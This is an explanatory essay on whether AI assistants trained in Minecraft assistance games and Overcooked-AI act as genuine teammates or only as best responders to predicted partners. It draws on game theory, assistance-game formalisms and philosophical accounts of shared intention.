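# Do trained assistants act as teammates? Evidence from Minecraft assistance games and Overcooked

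## The question, the two kinds of game and how agents are trained for them

Research on human–AI cooperation studies how a person and a software agent can work on the same task and share its outcome. Many experiments use video games, because researchers can record every move and pair one agent with many partners. In one experiment, an agent helps a person build a house in Minecraft without having seen the plan. Many others use a game based on Overcooked, in which two cooks make soup in a small kitchen. Researchers often call these agents teammates. That word may overstate what training produces, since an agent can also be useful by predicting what a person wants and will do, then choosing the action with the highest expected reward.

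A case from the Minecraft work shows how hard it is to tell which of the two is happening. Minecraft is a construction game in which players place and remove blocks, often building together. *Why Build an Assistant in Minecraft?* (Szlam, Gray and colleagues, 2019) describes its world as a three-dimensional grid in which every cell holds one material, usually air. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) gave a person the blueprint of a house and hid it from the assistant. The person marked the outline of the foundation on the ground while the assistant watched, and the assistant then dug out the area inside the outline.

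A good workmate would do that, but as Laidlaw and colleagues point out, digging a foundation takes very little knowledge of the goal. An agent that has learned from many houses what usually follows an outline could dig based on that prediction alone, without representing the house as something it and the builder are making together. The digging by itself therefore doesn't show whether the agent is working with the builder or only predicting what the builder will do. Theories of joint action differ on what working together requires beyond prediction. It helps to know first what kind of game the agents play and what their training rewards.

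### Games with a shared reward

Researchers describe both settings as two-player Markov games. A Markov game has a set of states, each of which fully describes a situation. In Overcooked, a state includes where each cook stands, what each is holding and how many onions are in each pot. Each player has a set of actions. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, which depends only on the current state and both players' actions. A reward function assigns each player a number at every step. A player's policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

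In the cooperative version, which Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) set out in *Who is Helping Whom?*, the two reward functions are one and the same, $R = R_1 = R_2$. This is a shared reward, or common payoff. Each player tries to maximise the expected return

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_1+\gamma\,r_2+\gamma^{2}r_3+\dots\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward that both players receive at step $t$. This is the average, over everything that chance may do, of all the rewards to come. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it arrives.

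Players who share a reward have no conflict of interest, but each still has to guess what the other will do, and a wrong guess can lose them much of the reward. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) use two small games to show that overestimating an opponent does an agent no harm, while overestimating a partner can hurt both players. In the competitive game, the agent picks the branch where it expects 3 points against a perfect opponent, and it gets 7 because the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent picks the branch that leads to 8 points if its partner plays well, but the partner makes a mistake and both get 1, the lowest payoff in the game.

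An assistance game is a Markov game with a shared reward and a set $\Theta$ of possible reward parameters $\theta$, which describe the goal. In the Minecraft game, $\theta$ is the blueprint, and players gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 point for each incorrect one. Each game starts with a randomly drawn state and value of $\theta$. The human sees $\theta$ and the assistant does not, so the human's policy $\pi_{\mathbf H}(a^{\mathbf H}\mid s,\theta)$ can depend on the goal, while the assistant's policy $\pi_{\mathbf R}(a^{\mathbf R}\mid h)$ can depend only on $h$, the history of states and actions so far. This history is the assistant's evidence about the goal. For example, a single block is compatible with almost any house, but a row of twenty suggests a wall. Szlam and colleagues had proposed an assistant that takes instructions through the game's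 text chat, but players in the game of Laidlaw and colleagues have no action for speaking, so the assistant has to infer the goal from the building itself.

Write $r_t(\theta)$ for the reward that both players receive at step $t$ when the goal is $\theta$. Over a game of $T$ steps, Laidlaw and colleagues score a pair of policies by their joint expected return,

$$J(\pi_{\mathbf H},\pi_{\mathbf R})=\mathbb{E}\left[r_1(\theta)+\gamma\,r_2(\theta)+\gamma^{2}r_3(\theta)+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}r_T(\theta)\right].$$

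The average covers both goals and chance events in play, so an assistant that builds one kind of house very well but spoils all the others will score badly. The reward always depends on the true $\theta$, including the part that the assistant has guessed wrong.

The idea goes back to *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014), which formalised the problem of helping someone whose actions are visible but whose goal is hidden, such as a cook with a particular dish in mind. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made the person a second player who chooses a policy, and its title is still used as another name for the assistance game.

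Once the human is a player, the human's best action may change. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A number $\theta$ between 0 and 1 says how much the human cares about paperclips, so that $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples are worth $\theta p+(1-\theta)q$. The human goes first and can make two items in any mix. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose that $\theta$ is 0.52 and that the robot starts by treating all values as equally likely. A human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. A robot that expects this behaviour would conclude that $\theta$ is above one half and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human made one of each instead, the robot would infer indifference and make 50 of each, worth 50. The human thus gives up 0.04 on the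 first move to gain 3.2 for both on the second. As *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) also explains, this incentive to teach arises indirectly from a shared payoff that only the human knows, without any separate reward for teaching.

### Overcooked-AI

Carroll and colleagues built Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of the commercial game, because they wanted a task where coordination is difficult but reinforcement learning still works. Two cooks move around a small grid. Each has six actions: a step in one of four directions, waiting, and "interact", whose effect depends on what the cook is facing. Dispensers supply unlimited onions and dishes. The cooks put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook for 20 time steps, transfer it to a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns 20 points for both players, regardless of who did the work.

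Some of the difficulty is physical. A cook or a stretch of counter can hold only one object at a time. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) notes that if both cooks try to step onto the same square, neither moves. Human participants learn the same rules in plain words. The instructions in *CooT* (2025), for example, explain the arrow keys and the space bar, say that two players cannot occupy one location, and set the goal of serving as many orders as possible before the level ends.

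Researchers have changed the details over the years, which affects score comparisons. Carroll and colleagues count reward over 400 time steps at 20 points a soup, while McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, use 1,000-step episodes and award 1 point a soup. According to the *Overcooked-AI* page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, the current release allows up to three ingredients in a soup, whereas the original required exactly three onions.

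Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens, called layouts. In Cramped Room, the cooks share a confined space and easily collide. In Asymmetric Advantages, they work in separate areas. *BCR-DRL* (2024) describes these areas as having unequal access to the cooking resources, so each cook does better at some jobs than others. Coordination Ring is a small room with an obstacle in the middle, and the cooks have to travel between opposite corners without blocking each other.

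The remaining two layouts test teamwork most directly. In Forced Coordination, a counter divides the kitchen. One cook can reach the onions and dishes, the other can reach the pots and the serving counter, and neither can serve a soup alone. The cooks can't collide, so success depends on handing over the right object at the right time. Counter Circuit is a loop around a long central counter. Either cook can do the whole job alone by carrying onions around the loop to the pots. A quicker but less obvious method is for one cook to place onions on the counter and the other to pick them up from the far side and fill the pot.

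*A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning* (Zhang and Kambhampati, 2014) distinguishes problems that a single agent can solve from problems with required cooperation, which no agent can solve alone. Biswas and colleagues apply this distinction to these kitchens, where cooperation is required in Forced Coordination and optional in Counter Circuit. A delivered soup in Forced Coordination proves that both cooks contributed, but in Counter Circuit one cook may have done everything while the other stood idle. A person who gives up on an unresponsive partner there may still get a respectable score. Passing onions in Counter Circuit is also risky, because the cook who puts them on the counter has wasted the effort if nobody picks them up.

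Both cooks in Overcooked see the whole kitchen and know what earns points, but neither knows what the other will do next. They have to coordinate which pot to use, which way to go around each other and who fetches the dish. The Minecraft assistant has to do some of this coordination too, but first it must work out what to build, which its partner already knows. The person can finish the house without help, but the assistant can't finish it alone because it has no blueprint.

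The contrast is less sharp with real people, who may bring their own goals to a game with a published score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a variant of Overcooked that has tomatoes as well as onions, and a player who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes. The rules don't mention this preference, so it is hidden from the player's partner, much like $\theta$. A partner who assumes that both players only want the most points, and so keeps adding onions to the pot, will spoil the soup.

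### How researchers train the agents and test them

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The agent acts and receives rewards, and an algorithm adjusts its policy to make the actions that led to more reward more probable. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. An untrained agent in Overcooked moves at random and would almost never complete a soup, so the algorithm would have almost no reward to learn from. Carroll and colleagues therefore gave small extra rewards for useful steps, such as putting an onion in a pot or picking up a dish while a soup was cooking, and reduced them to zero as training went on.

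The task needs two players, and the easiest partner to provide for the learner is a copy of itself. This is called self-play. In McDonald and Gonzalez's version, a single set of network parameters controls both cooks and learns to act from either position. Suppose that in Coordination Ring the two copies happen to settle on walking clockwise. They never get in each other's way and the score rises, so they have no reason to learn what to do when a cook comes from the other direction.

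Testing an agent with a copy of itself would not reveal the gap, so researchers also use cross-play, in which they pair the agent with partners it did not train with. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) uses "cross-play" for pairing agents from independent training runs. If a second run settles on anticlockwise, its cook and the clockwise one will meet head-on and block each other, though each was excellent in its own training. More broadly, the unfamiliar partner may be any other program or a person. Zero-shot coordination is the ability to work well with such a partner without practising together first.

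*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) reduces the problem to a game with a single choice. Two players each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same one, they score 1 point for any of nine levers or 0.9 for the tenth, and otherwise they score nothing. Agents trained together through self-play can settle on any of the nine and score 1. But nothing distinguishes those nine from one another, so if two agents trained separately each settle on one at random, they will match one time in nine, for an average score of about 0.11. The tenth lever scores slightly less, but it is the only one that agents who haven't trained together could reliably agree on.

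Another way to prepare an agent for people is behaviour cloning, which is supervised training of a policy to copy recorded human actions. Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing roughly 16 games on each layout, then trained a network to predict the probability of each of the six actions in a given situation. If the people in the recordings usually fetched a dish while the soup was still cooking, the clone will usually do so too. The training doesn't use the score, so the clone copies detours as well as shortcuts. The clone can also get stuck walking into the other cook repeatedly, so Carroll and colleagues made it take a random action when stuck.

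A cloned cook is one kind of human model, a program that stands in for a person during training or testing. Other human models are derived from the reward by assuming that people choose nearly the best action. Laidlaw and colleagues tried both kinds in Minecraft, along with a third that combines cloning with planning ahead. An agent should be tested with a different model from the one it trained with, so Carroll and colleagues divided their recordings in two and cloned a separate model from each half. They trained agents with the first and kept the second, which they call the proxy human, for testing. Neither model learns during a game, as people do when they notice that a partner always takes the same route, so a high score with the proxy human is only indirect evidence of how the agent would do with a person.

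Given a human model, the agent can learn a best response to it, which is the policy that earns the most reward when the partner's policy is taken as fixed. Carroll and colleagues give an example from the kitchen. The person stands near the dishes and a finished soup, and the agent faces a pot that still lacks an onion. Given the kitchen's layout, the best joint plan is for the person to add the onion and the agent to deliver the soup. But the person appears to be reaching for a dish. An agent that follows the best joint plan also heads for the dishes, duplicating the person's work. The best response to this person is to get the onion.

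Carroll and colleagues trained agents on this principle by making the cloned cook part of the environment, so its choices help determine how the kitchen changes from one step to the next, as the boiling of the soup does. AssistanceZero, the learning algorithm of Laidlaw and colleagues, also looks for a best response to a human model fixed beforehand. Fern and colleagues had treated the person in the same way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues objected to this feature of Fern and colleagues' model because a person who is part of the environment has no reason to teach. In their own version, the human also makes decisions, and the two players solve the problem together. The Minecraft assistant plays a game as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it, but it trains with a partner like the one in Fern and colleagues' model, which responds to the blocks in front of it by a rule that the assistant's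 training never changes.

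## What would count as acting as a teammate rather than predicting a partner

An agent that has learned the best response to such a partner may still do everything a good teammate would do. Whether it lacks anything depends on how people think when they work together, and philosophers and economists disagree about that. The account closest to the mathematics of these games is team reasoning, a theory that Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed from the 1990s onwards. It addresses a choice that almost everyone finds obvious but that standard game theory cannot justify.

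### Team reasoning and the Hi-Lo game

Colman and Gold (2017), in *Team reasoning*, illustrate the choice with a fire. Two children are in one room of a burning building and a third is in another. Two neighbours get in by different entrances, each aware of the other, and a rescue will succeed only if both go straight to the same room. They save two children if both choose the first room, one if both choose the second, and none if they split up. Bacharach named this kind of game Hi-Lo. Both players receive the number in the cell:

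| | Partner plays Hi | Partner plays Lo |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays Hi** | 2 | 0 |
| **Player plays Lo** | 0 | 1 |

In standard game theory, each player chooses a best response to what she expects the other to do. Karpus and Gold (2016) explain in *Team Reasoning* that this leaves two solutions, because Hi is the best response to Hi and Lo is the best response to Lo. Both pairs are Nash equilibria, which means neither player can do better by changing only her own choice. If $p$ is the probability that the partner plays Hi, then Hi is worth $2p$ and Lo is worth $1-p$, so Hi is better whenever $p$ is above one third. But the rules don't supply a value for $p$, and each player has a reason to play Hi only if she expects the other to play it.

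Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, reject several ways out of this circle. One is to assume that the partner is equally likely to play Hi or Lo. With $p$ at one half, Hi is worth 1 and Lo is worth 0.5, so the player should choose Hi. But a partner who follows the same argument will play Hi for certain, which contradicts the assumption. Another is to point out that the pair (Hi, Hi) stands out, but a player has a reason to aim for a conspicuous outcome only if she expects her partner to aim for it too. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten added an axiom that rational players choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone. They regarded it as a stopgap, and Harsanyi later gave it up.

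Making the players care about each other doesn't help either. Suppose that each gives weight $\lambda$ to her own payoff $x_i$ and weight $1-\lambda$ to her partner's payoff $x_j$, so that she maximises

$$\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j .$$

In Hi-Lo the two payoffs are always equal, so this expression has the same value whatever $\lambda$ is. Even a perfectly unselfish pair therefore faces the same payoff table and the same circular reasoning. The same applies to agents trained on a shared reward, because sharing a reward means that $x_i=x_j$ everywhere.

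A best responder chooses the action that best achieves what she wants, given what the other player will probably do. A team reasoner instead looks for the combination of actions that is best for the pair and, if there is exactly one, does her part of it. In Hi-Lo that combination is (Hi, Hi), so she plays Hi. In this theory, agents still choose the best available option, but the pair can count as an agent.

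Colman and Gold cite experiments in which virtually everyone chose Hi. A best responder needs only that fact to choose Hi too. A program trained on recordings of people playing Hi-Lo might estimate $p$ at 0.95. Hi is then worth 1.9 and Lo 0.05, so the program plays Hi without any notion of a team. It may not even need recordings, because the coin-toss argument, though it fails as a proof about rational players, describes training that starts from random play rather well. If two learning programs both start with random moves, Hi earns 1 on average and Lo earns 0.5, so both programs will shift towards Hi, which raises Hi's average payoff further.

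Playing Hi is therefore not evidence of team reasoning. Best responding and team reasoning lead to different choices when the partner's habits are bad or unknown. A best responder trained among people who always play Lo will also play Lo, and will keep doing so with a newcomer who would have been willing to play Hi. A team reasoner would try Hi if she thought the newcomer was also reasoning as part of a team. Bacharach extended the theory to cover players who are unsure how their partner reasons.

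Many joint tasks also involve risk. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or each go after a hare. Colman and Gold give Robert Aumann's version, in which each hunter gets 9 if both go for the stag and 7 if both go for hares. If only one goes for the stag, he gets 0 and the other gets 8. A best responder will therefore go for the stag only if it is more than seven-eighths sure that its partner will too. Passing onions across the counter in Counter Circuit is a similar gamble, although there both cooks lose out if the effort is wasted. If an agent trains with partners that usually ignore onions on the counter, it will learn to carry them around the loop itself, which is the best response to those partners.

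Supporters of team reasoning disagree about what makes someone start thinking as "we". For Bacharach, it depends on how a person happens to see the situation, much as the same drawing can look like a goblet or two faces, and she doesn't control it. Sugden thinks people can choose to reason as members of a team, perhaps on condition that others do the same. Susan Hurley thought a person could reason her way there by asking whether she or the team was better able to achieve her goals. Hurley also judged rationality by patterns of behaviour, so even a crude rule of thumb could produce rational choices. Karpus and Gold suggest treating team reasoning as a description of a decision's goal and logic that leaves open how the brain carries it out. On that reading, a neural network might count as a team reasoner if its choices followed the logic in enough different situations, though playing well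 with a familiar partner would be far from enough.

### Shared intentions and commitments

Team reasoning concerns a single choice, whereas philosophers of joint action study longer activities, such as painting a house, and ask how doing something together differs from doing it side by side. Butterfill (2025), in *Three strategies for shared intention*, compares two friends who wash the dishes together with two unsociable people who wash theirs in the same cramped communal kitchen. The unsociable pair may have to coordinate tightly, politely anticipating each other's movements and working around them, so coordination isn't enough to make an activity joint. Two Overcooked agents that rarely collide in Cramped Room could likewise be coordinating without acting together.

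According to Michael Bratman, the friends have a shared intention and the others do not. *Bratman on Shared Intentional Action*, a set of lecture notes, gives the core of his account for two people and an activity J:

1. I intend that we J, and you intend that we J.
2. Each of us intends that we J because of both these intentions, and by way of subplans that mesh.
3. All this is common knowledge between us: we each know it, know that the other knows it, and so on.

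Subplans mesh when it is possible to carry them all out. If two cooks each plan to fetch the only clean dish, their subplans don't mesh. *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, Ludwig's review of Bratman's 2014 book, describes a fuller version in which each person's intention lasts only as long as the other's, and the two respond to each other's plans and actions as they go. In *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992), Bratman also required mutual support, a willingness to help the other person do her part if she needs it.

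The digging in Minecraft meshes with the outline the person drew, but Bratman also requires each party to intend this fit and count on the other's intention. Ludwig describes four neighbours around a courtyard who each practise the national anthem at six o'clock with the windows open. Each knows what the other three will sing but doesn't know that they know the same about her. Each intends that they all sing it together, and plans to bring this about by joining in. They all sing at once, as each intended, but they don't sing together intentionally, because nobody's plan treats the others as sharing that plan. An assistant that predicts where a builder will dig and then digs there is in much the same position.

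An agent that fails Bratman's test may still be acting jointly, because he offers his conditions as sufficient and accepts that other arrangements might also be sufficient. Ludwig thinks some of the conditions are too strict. He borrows Bratman's example of two singers who wouldn't help each other if one faltered but still intentionally sing a duet together. He adds an example of two people who agree to paint half a house each but misunderstand where one of them should start. Their subplans don't fully mesh, but they still paint the house together. So joint action doesn't always require willingness to help, even if that is much of what people hope for in a teammate.

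Raimo Tuomela distinguished two ways of pursuing a common goal. In the we-mode, a person acts for the group's reasons. She might lay a block because she thinks, "Our wall needs a block here." In the I-mode, she acts for her own reasons, which may include the group's goal. She might lay the same block because she thinks, "I want this wall to go up, and it will go up sooner if I lay this." A shared reward gives players one feature that Tuomela required of the we-mode, that the goal can't succeed for one member without succeeding for all. It doesn't give them the collective commitment he also required, by which members owe it to each other to take part. A best responder with a shared reward thus fits Tuomela's description of someone who pursues the group's goal in the I-mode.

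Margaret Gilbert argues in *Walking Together* (1990) that going for a walk together requires a joint commitment that neither person can cancel alone. If one of them leaves without a word, the other is entitled to object, whereas a stranger who happened to be keeping pace would owe no explanation. No Overcooked score could show that an agent has such a commitment, because an agent can play every game to the end without having made one.

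In *Teamwork* (1991), Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque put part of the idea in a form that a programmer can implement. In their account, a team member who privately discovers that the team has already reached its shared goal, or never can, takes on the new goal of making this known to the others. Each member is free to stop only when everyone knows, and knows that the others know. For example, a cook who finds that the last pot is broken has to let her partner, who is still chopping onions, know before she stops.

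### Why a shared reward does not make a teammate

These accounts differ considerably, but all require more than common interests for acting together. One can argue from this premise that a successful assistant may be only a best responder.

A shared reward determines what an agent maximises but not how it chooses. In Hi-Lo, a team reasoner and a well-informed best responder want the same thing and pick the same option through different reasoning.

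Training against a human model, as with AssistanceZero or a cloned cook, also fixes the human's policy $\pi_{\mathbf H}$, and the other player then drops out of the mathematics. Let $T(s'\mid s,a^{\mathbf H},a^{\mathbf R})$ be the probability that the game moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the two players take the actions shown. The assistant can average over what the human will do,

$$P(s'\mid s,\theta,a^{\mathbf R})=\sum_{a^{\mathbf H}}\pi_{\mathbf H}(a^{\mathbf H}\mid s,\theta)\,T(s'\mid s,a^{\mathbf H},a^{\mathbf R}),$$

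and what remains is a world with one decision-maker, whose actions have uncertain effects that depend on an unknown $\theta$. Rohin Shah and colleagues set out this reduction in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). The result is a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model for one agent that has to act without seeing the whole state of its environment, which here includes the human.

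The human's actions still matter, but as evidence. After each one, the assistant can revise its probabilities $b(\theta)$ for the possible goals by Bayes' rule,

$$b'(\theta)\propto b(\theta)\,\pi_{\mathbf H}(a^{\mathbf H}\mid s,\theta).$$

Suppose a wall and a tower are equally likely, and the human model places its next block sideways 80 per cent of the time when building a wall and 20 per cent when building a tower. One sideways block raises the probability of a wall to 0.8, and a second raises it to about 0.94. A weather forecaster could infer the chance of rain from clouds in the same way. In Overcooked the goal is known, so an agent with a single fixed partner has an even simpler problem. If it trains with many partners, the hidden variable is which one it is playing with.

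An agent can solve a one-agent problem perfectly without considering what the pair should do, so a high reward doesn't show that the agent acts as a teammate. This argument is only about the problem the agent is trained to solve. A network might solve that problem with an internal plan for both players if such a plan happened to predict people well. The reward can't show whether any network does this, because that depends on what the network computes.

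The reduction also depends on holding the human's policy fixed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who let both players decide, looked instead for the pair of policies with the highest joint return,

$$\max_{\pi_{\mathbf H},\,\pi_{\mathbf R}} J(\pi_{\mathbf H},\pi_{\mathbf R}),$$

which is a team reasoner's question in algebraic form. Their proof also arrives at a problem with one decision-maker, but this time the decision-maker stands for the team. They imagine a coordinator who doesn't know $\theta$. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that says what to do for each possible $\theta$. The best plan for the coordinator is the best plan for the pair, and each player then carries out her own part. What this can't guarantee is that a real person will follow the rule meant for her.

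Self-play falls somewhere between the two approaches. Both policies change together to raise a single score, so training searches for a good combination. But the only team is the agent and its copy, as with the two cooks that settled on walking clockwise.

### A worked example

The following game, constructed for illustration, shows what can depend on the choice between fixing the human and solving for both players. A person wants a hut on either the north plot or the south plot. The two are equally likely, and only she knows which it is. She moves first. She can clear the path, a safe action worth 2 in either case, or she can plant a flag on the plot she wants, a signal worth only 1. The assistant then builds the hut, which is worth 4 on the right plot and 0 on the wrong one. Both receive the total. To keep the game small, suppose that she has to use the same kind of opening whichever plot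 she wants. The average totals are:

| | Assistant guesses regardless | Assistant follows a flag if it sees one |
|---|---|---|
| **Human clears the path** | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| **Human plants a flag** | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 4 = 5 |

The game has two equilibria. In the first, the human always clears the path, the assistant ignores flags, and both earn 4. She would earn only 3 by planting flags that the assistant ignores, and the assistant would gain nothing by watching for flags that she never plants. In the second, she plants flags, the assistant follows them, and both earn 5, so neither has a reason to change. The game therefore contains a Hi-Lo problem, though a milder one than the original, because an assistant loses nothing by watching for flags that never come. If watching reduced its payoff by even 0.1, an assistant whose partner always cleared the path would do strictly better to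 stop.

An assistant trained against a human model that always clears the path can earn at most 4 with that partner, whatever learning algorithm is used. Training never rewards it for reading flags, so it hasn't learned how to respond when a real person plants one. An assistant trained against a model that plants flags earns 5. A best responder can therefore end up at either equilibrium, depending on the human model. Solving for both policies together directly finds the pair that earns 5.

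Joint optimisation no longer picks out a single plan if the restriction on openings is removed. The human could then clear the path when she wants the north plot and plant a flag when she wants the south. The assistant would read a cleared path as "north", and the pair would earn 5.5 on average. The reverse plan, in which a cleared path means "south", would earn just as much, so the two tie for best. Colman and Gold acknowledge that team reasoning may give no recommendation when no outcome is uniquely best. The partners would need a convention or a conversation to settle on a plan, as they would to settle on one of the nine identical levers in the lever game.

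### Less demanding accounts, and a dispute about the word

Some philosophers and psychologists would reject the contrast between predicting and acting together. In *A Minimal Architecture for Joint Action* (2010), Cordula Vesper, Stephen Butterfill and colleagues require only that each agent represent the goal and its own task, monitor and predict progress, and adjust its behaviour to make coordination easier. Prediction is therefore part of joint action on their account, and an agent need not represent its partner's task. Elisabeth Pacherie's "shared intention lite" (2013) also requires less than Bratman's structure of intentions about intentions, and builds on team reasoning instead. An Overcooked agent could come close to meeting the minimal standard without meeting Pacherie's.

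Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, can use Bratman's description of the roles shared intentions play. *Bratman on Shared Intentional Action* lists three: coordinating people's actions, coordinating their planning, and structuring their bargaining. Two people who share an intention to cook dinner time their chopping and frying, bring ingredients that go together, and argue about the menu on the assumption that they will both be cooking. A trained agent could coordinate its actions with a partner's well, but it has no obvious way to bargain in a game where players can't discuss anything.

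Butterfill's more recent work suggests that looking for a single verdict may be a mistake. He distinguishes three strategies for explaining shared intention, which treat it as one mental state that belongs to two people, as the state of a larger agent of which they are parts, or as a pattern in their individual states. He argues that each strategy correctly describes some cases, even among groups of two or three. This is because people can try to live up to a theory of what they are doing and hold themselves to its norms, whereas a baker's theory of rising dough makes no difference to the dough. Living up to a theory is a harder test for a trained agent than any minimal account sets, because the agent must hold itself to a standard as well as behave in a way that fits one.

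Team reasoning isn't limited to humans. A programmer can have a robot rank joint plans by their value to the group, choose the best and carry out its own part, and researchers have written planners for both cooks in Overcooked. With a human partner, the robot also has to estimate which plan the person would regard as best, and replan when the person does something else. The robot is then still making predictions, but about the person's part in a common plan. A teammate may therefore need a model of its partner as much as a best responder does, so finding such a model inside an agent wouldn't show which of the two it is.

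Schmidt and Loidolt (2023), in *Interacting with Machines*, distinguish four kinds of interaction. In coordination, human and machine pursue different goals while taking each other into account. In collaboration, they share a goal set by the human, and people have anticipated everything the machine might do. Cooperation is the same, except that people have not anticipated everything the machine might do. Social partnership is the everyday relation between people who act together, and it requires broadly equal participants. Schmidt and Loidolt call collaboration and cooperation weak forms of partnership. By these definitions the Minecraft assistant cooperates, since the person sets the goal and the assistant learns its moves rather than following a script, so it can be a weak partner without being a social one.

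Whether to call an AI system a "teammate" at all is a separate question, and researchers still disagree about it. *Should We Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?*, which the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published online in 2025, collects essays on it. *What's in a Name?* (2026) compares how people accept an AI system in the role of teammate, support or tool, and observes that people have adopted "teammate" faster than the evidence justifies. Sarkar (2023) objects to "collaboration" too, because it misleads and hides the human labour behind AI systems, and prefers "tool" or "instrument". In Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Make the Team*, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni says that calling AI a partner is a mistake because the word anthropomorphises it. In Purdue University's *Teammate or tool?* (2026), the psychologist Alexandra Harris-Watson says her recent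 work suggests that the "teammate" label may make people less willing to work with AI agents. She also fears that employees may take it as a sign that their organisation values them less.

Only Etzioni's objection depends on what the system is like. Even if an agent passed every test of joint action, Sarkar's point about labour would still stand, and employees might still dislike the label.

### Behaviours that could tell the two apart

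An agent's behaviour in a game can still count as evidence if the test puts it in situations its training didn't cover. With familiar partners, a teammate and an agent that only predicts its partner would behave in nearly the same way, because training reinforces any habit that raises the reward, including habits that look considerate. A best responder will step aside for a blocked partner if doing so has raised its reward before. Failures are ambiguous too, since an agent might have a plan for both players but lack the skill to carry it out.

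Some of the behaviours below distinguish a teammate from an agent predicting its partner better than others. Adjusting to a change of plan is weak evidence on its own, because an agent that updates its probabilities will also adjust. That agent may respond late, however, if it relies on the assistance game keeping $\theta$ fixed throughout, because it will weigh the change of mind against all the evidence for the old goal. Announcing that the goal is off would be stronger evidence, but it is hard to test where agents cannot speak. Where they can, a best responder might also make the announcement if it predicted that this would save the partner wasted effort.

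| Behaviour | Account that calls for it | What a teammate would do | What a best responder would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking up a partner's better plan | Bratman's mutual responsiveness | Start collecting onions when the partner begins to pass them over the counter | Collect them if training partners made this pay; otherwise keep to its own route |
| Helping a partner who is stuck | Bratman's mutual support | Clear the way or take over the task, even when the difficulty is a new one | Help where its model predicts a gain; possibly do nothing if its training partners never got stuck in this way |
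| Choosing the best joint option with a stranger | Team reasoning | Try the option that is uniquely best for the pair, if the stranger seems likely to reason the same way | Choose whatever did best against its training partners, which may be Lo |
| Announcing that the goal is off | Cohen and Levesque's duty to inform | Let the partner know before stopping work | Stop, and inform the partner only if its model predicts that this raises the reward |
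| Adjusting when the partner changes plan | Bratman's meshing subplans | Treat the change as a reason to revise the common plan | Update its prediction, perhaps slowly if its model assumes that goals never change |

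## Minecraft building assistants tested with simulated humans

Until recently, researchers could hardly have run such tests on an assistant that doesn't know the goal, because the games were too small. Laidlaw and colleagues describe earlier assistance games as two-dimensional gridworlds with around ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. With ten goals, an assistant can update the probability of each after every move. That stops working when the goal is a whole building. Exact planning under this much uncertainty is intractable, and many researchers had dismissed assistance games for complex tasks.

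### The building game

The Minecraft Building Assistance Game takes place on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air. At each step, a player can wait, move one cell in any of six directions, break a block or place one. Placing a block means choosing a cell and a material, so there are over 20,000 actions, although most are impossible at any given moment. Both players have unlimited blocks. In another version, players have to collect materials, so an assistant could help just by fetching them, without knowing anything about the house.

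There are about $10^{400}$ possible goals, too many for an assistant to consider one at a time, but people's houses have a lot in common. When Szlam and colleagues proposed studying assistants in Minecraft, they expected requests to cluster in a tiny part of what the game allows, since hardly anyone would ask for a random heap of blocks. The goals in the assistance game come from their research programme, CraftAssist, which recorded what people built when asked to make any house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues scaled many of these houses down to fit the grid and tested the assistants only on houses kept out of training.

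The reward is the fall in edit distance to the goal. Edit distance, written $d(s,\theta)$, is the smallest number of placements and removals that would turn the current state $s$ into the house $\theta$. If a step changes the state from $s$ to $s'$, both players receive

$$R=d(s,\theta)-d(s',\theta).$$

The paper prints the two terms the other way round, which would reward mistakes, but its text makes clear that correct actions earn points.

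If we ignore the discount factor, these rewards add up over a whole game to the starting distance minus the final distance. A block that one player places by mistake and the other removes cancels out. The total is the same whoever did the building, so it can't be used to tell whether an assistant helped. Laidlaw and colleagues report how much of the house the pair finished, how many blocks the human placed or broke, and what share of the house the assistant built. A useful assistant should reduce the number of blocks the human places or breaks without reducing how much of the house gets finished.

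### Why a standard method learned to build almost nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the policy in small steps. They paired it with a simulated human made by behaviour cloning. Working alone, the simulated human finished 70.8 per cent of a house with 200 block placements and removals. With the PPO assistant, it finished 71.6 per cent with 203, and the assistant did 0.0 per cent of the building.

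PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the blueprint, but when the blueprint was hidden, the reward was too noisy to learn from. Placing a block that is 70 per cent likely to belong in the house gains points on average, but it still loses a point three times in ten. The human model may also gain or lose a point in the same step, and PPO receives only the sum. Early in training, the assistant acts almost at random, so most of its blocks are wrong. The clearest pattern in the rewards is then that building loses points, so the assistant learns not to build.

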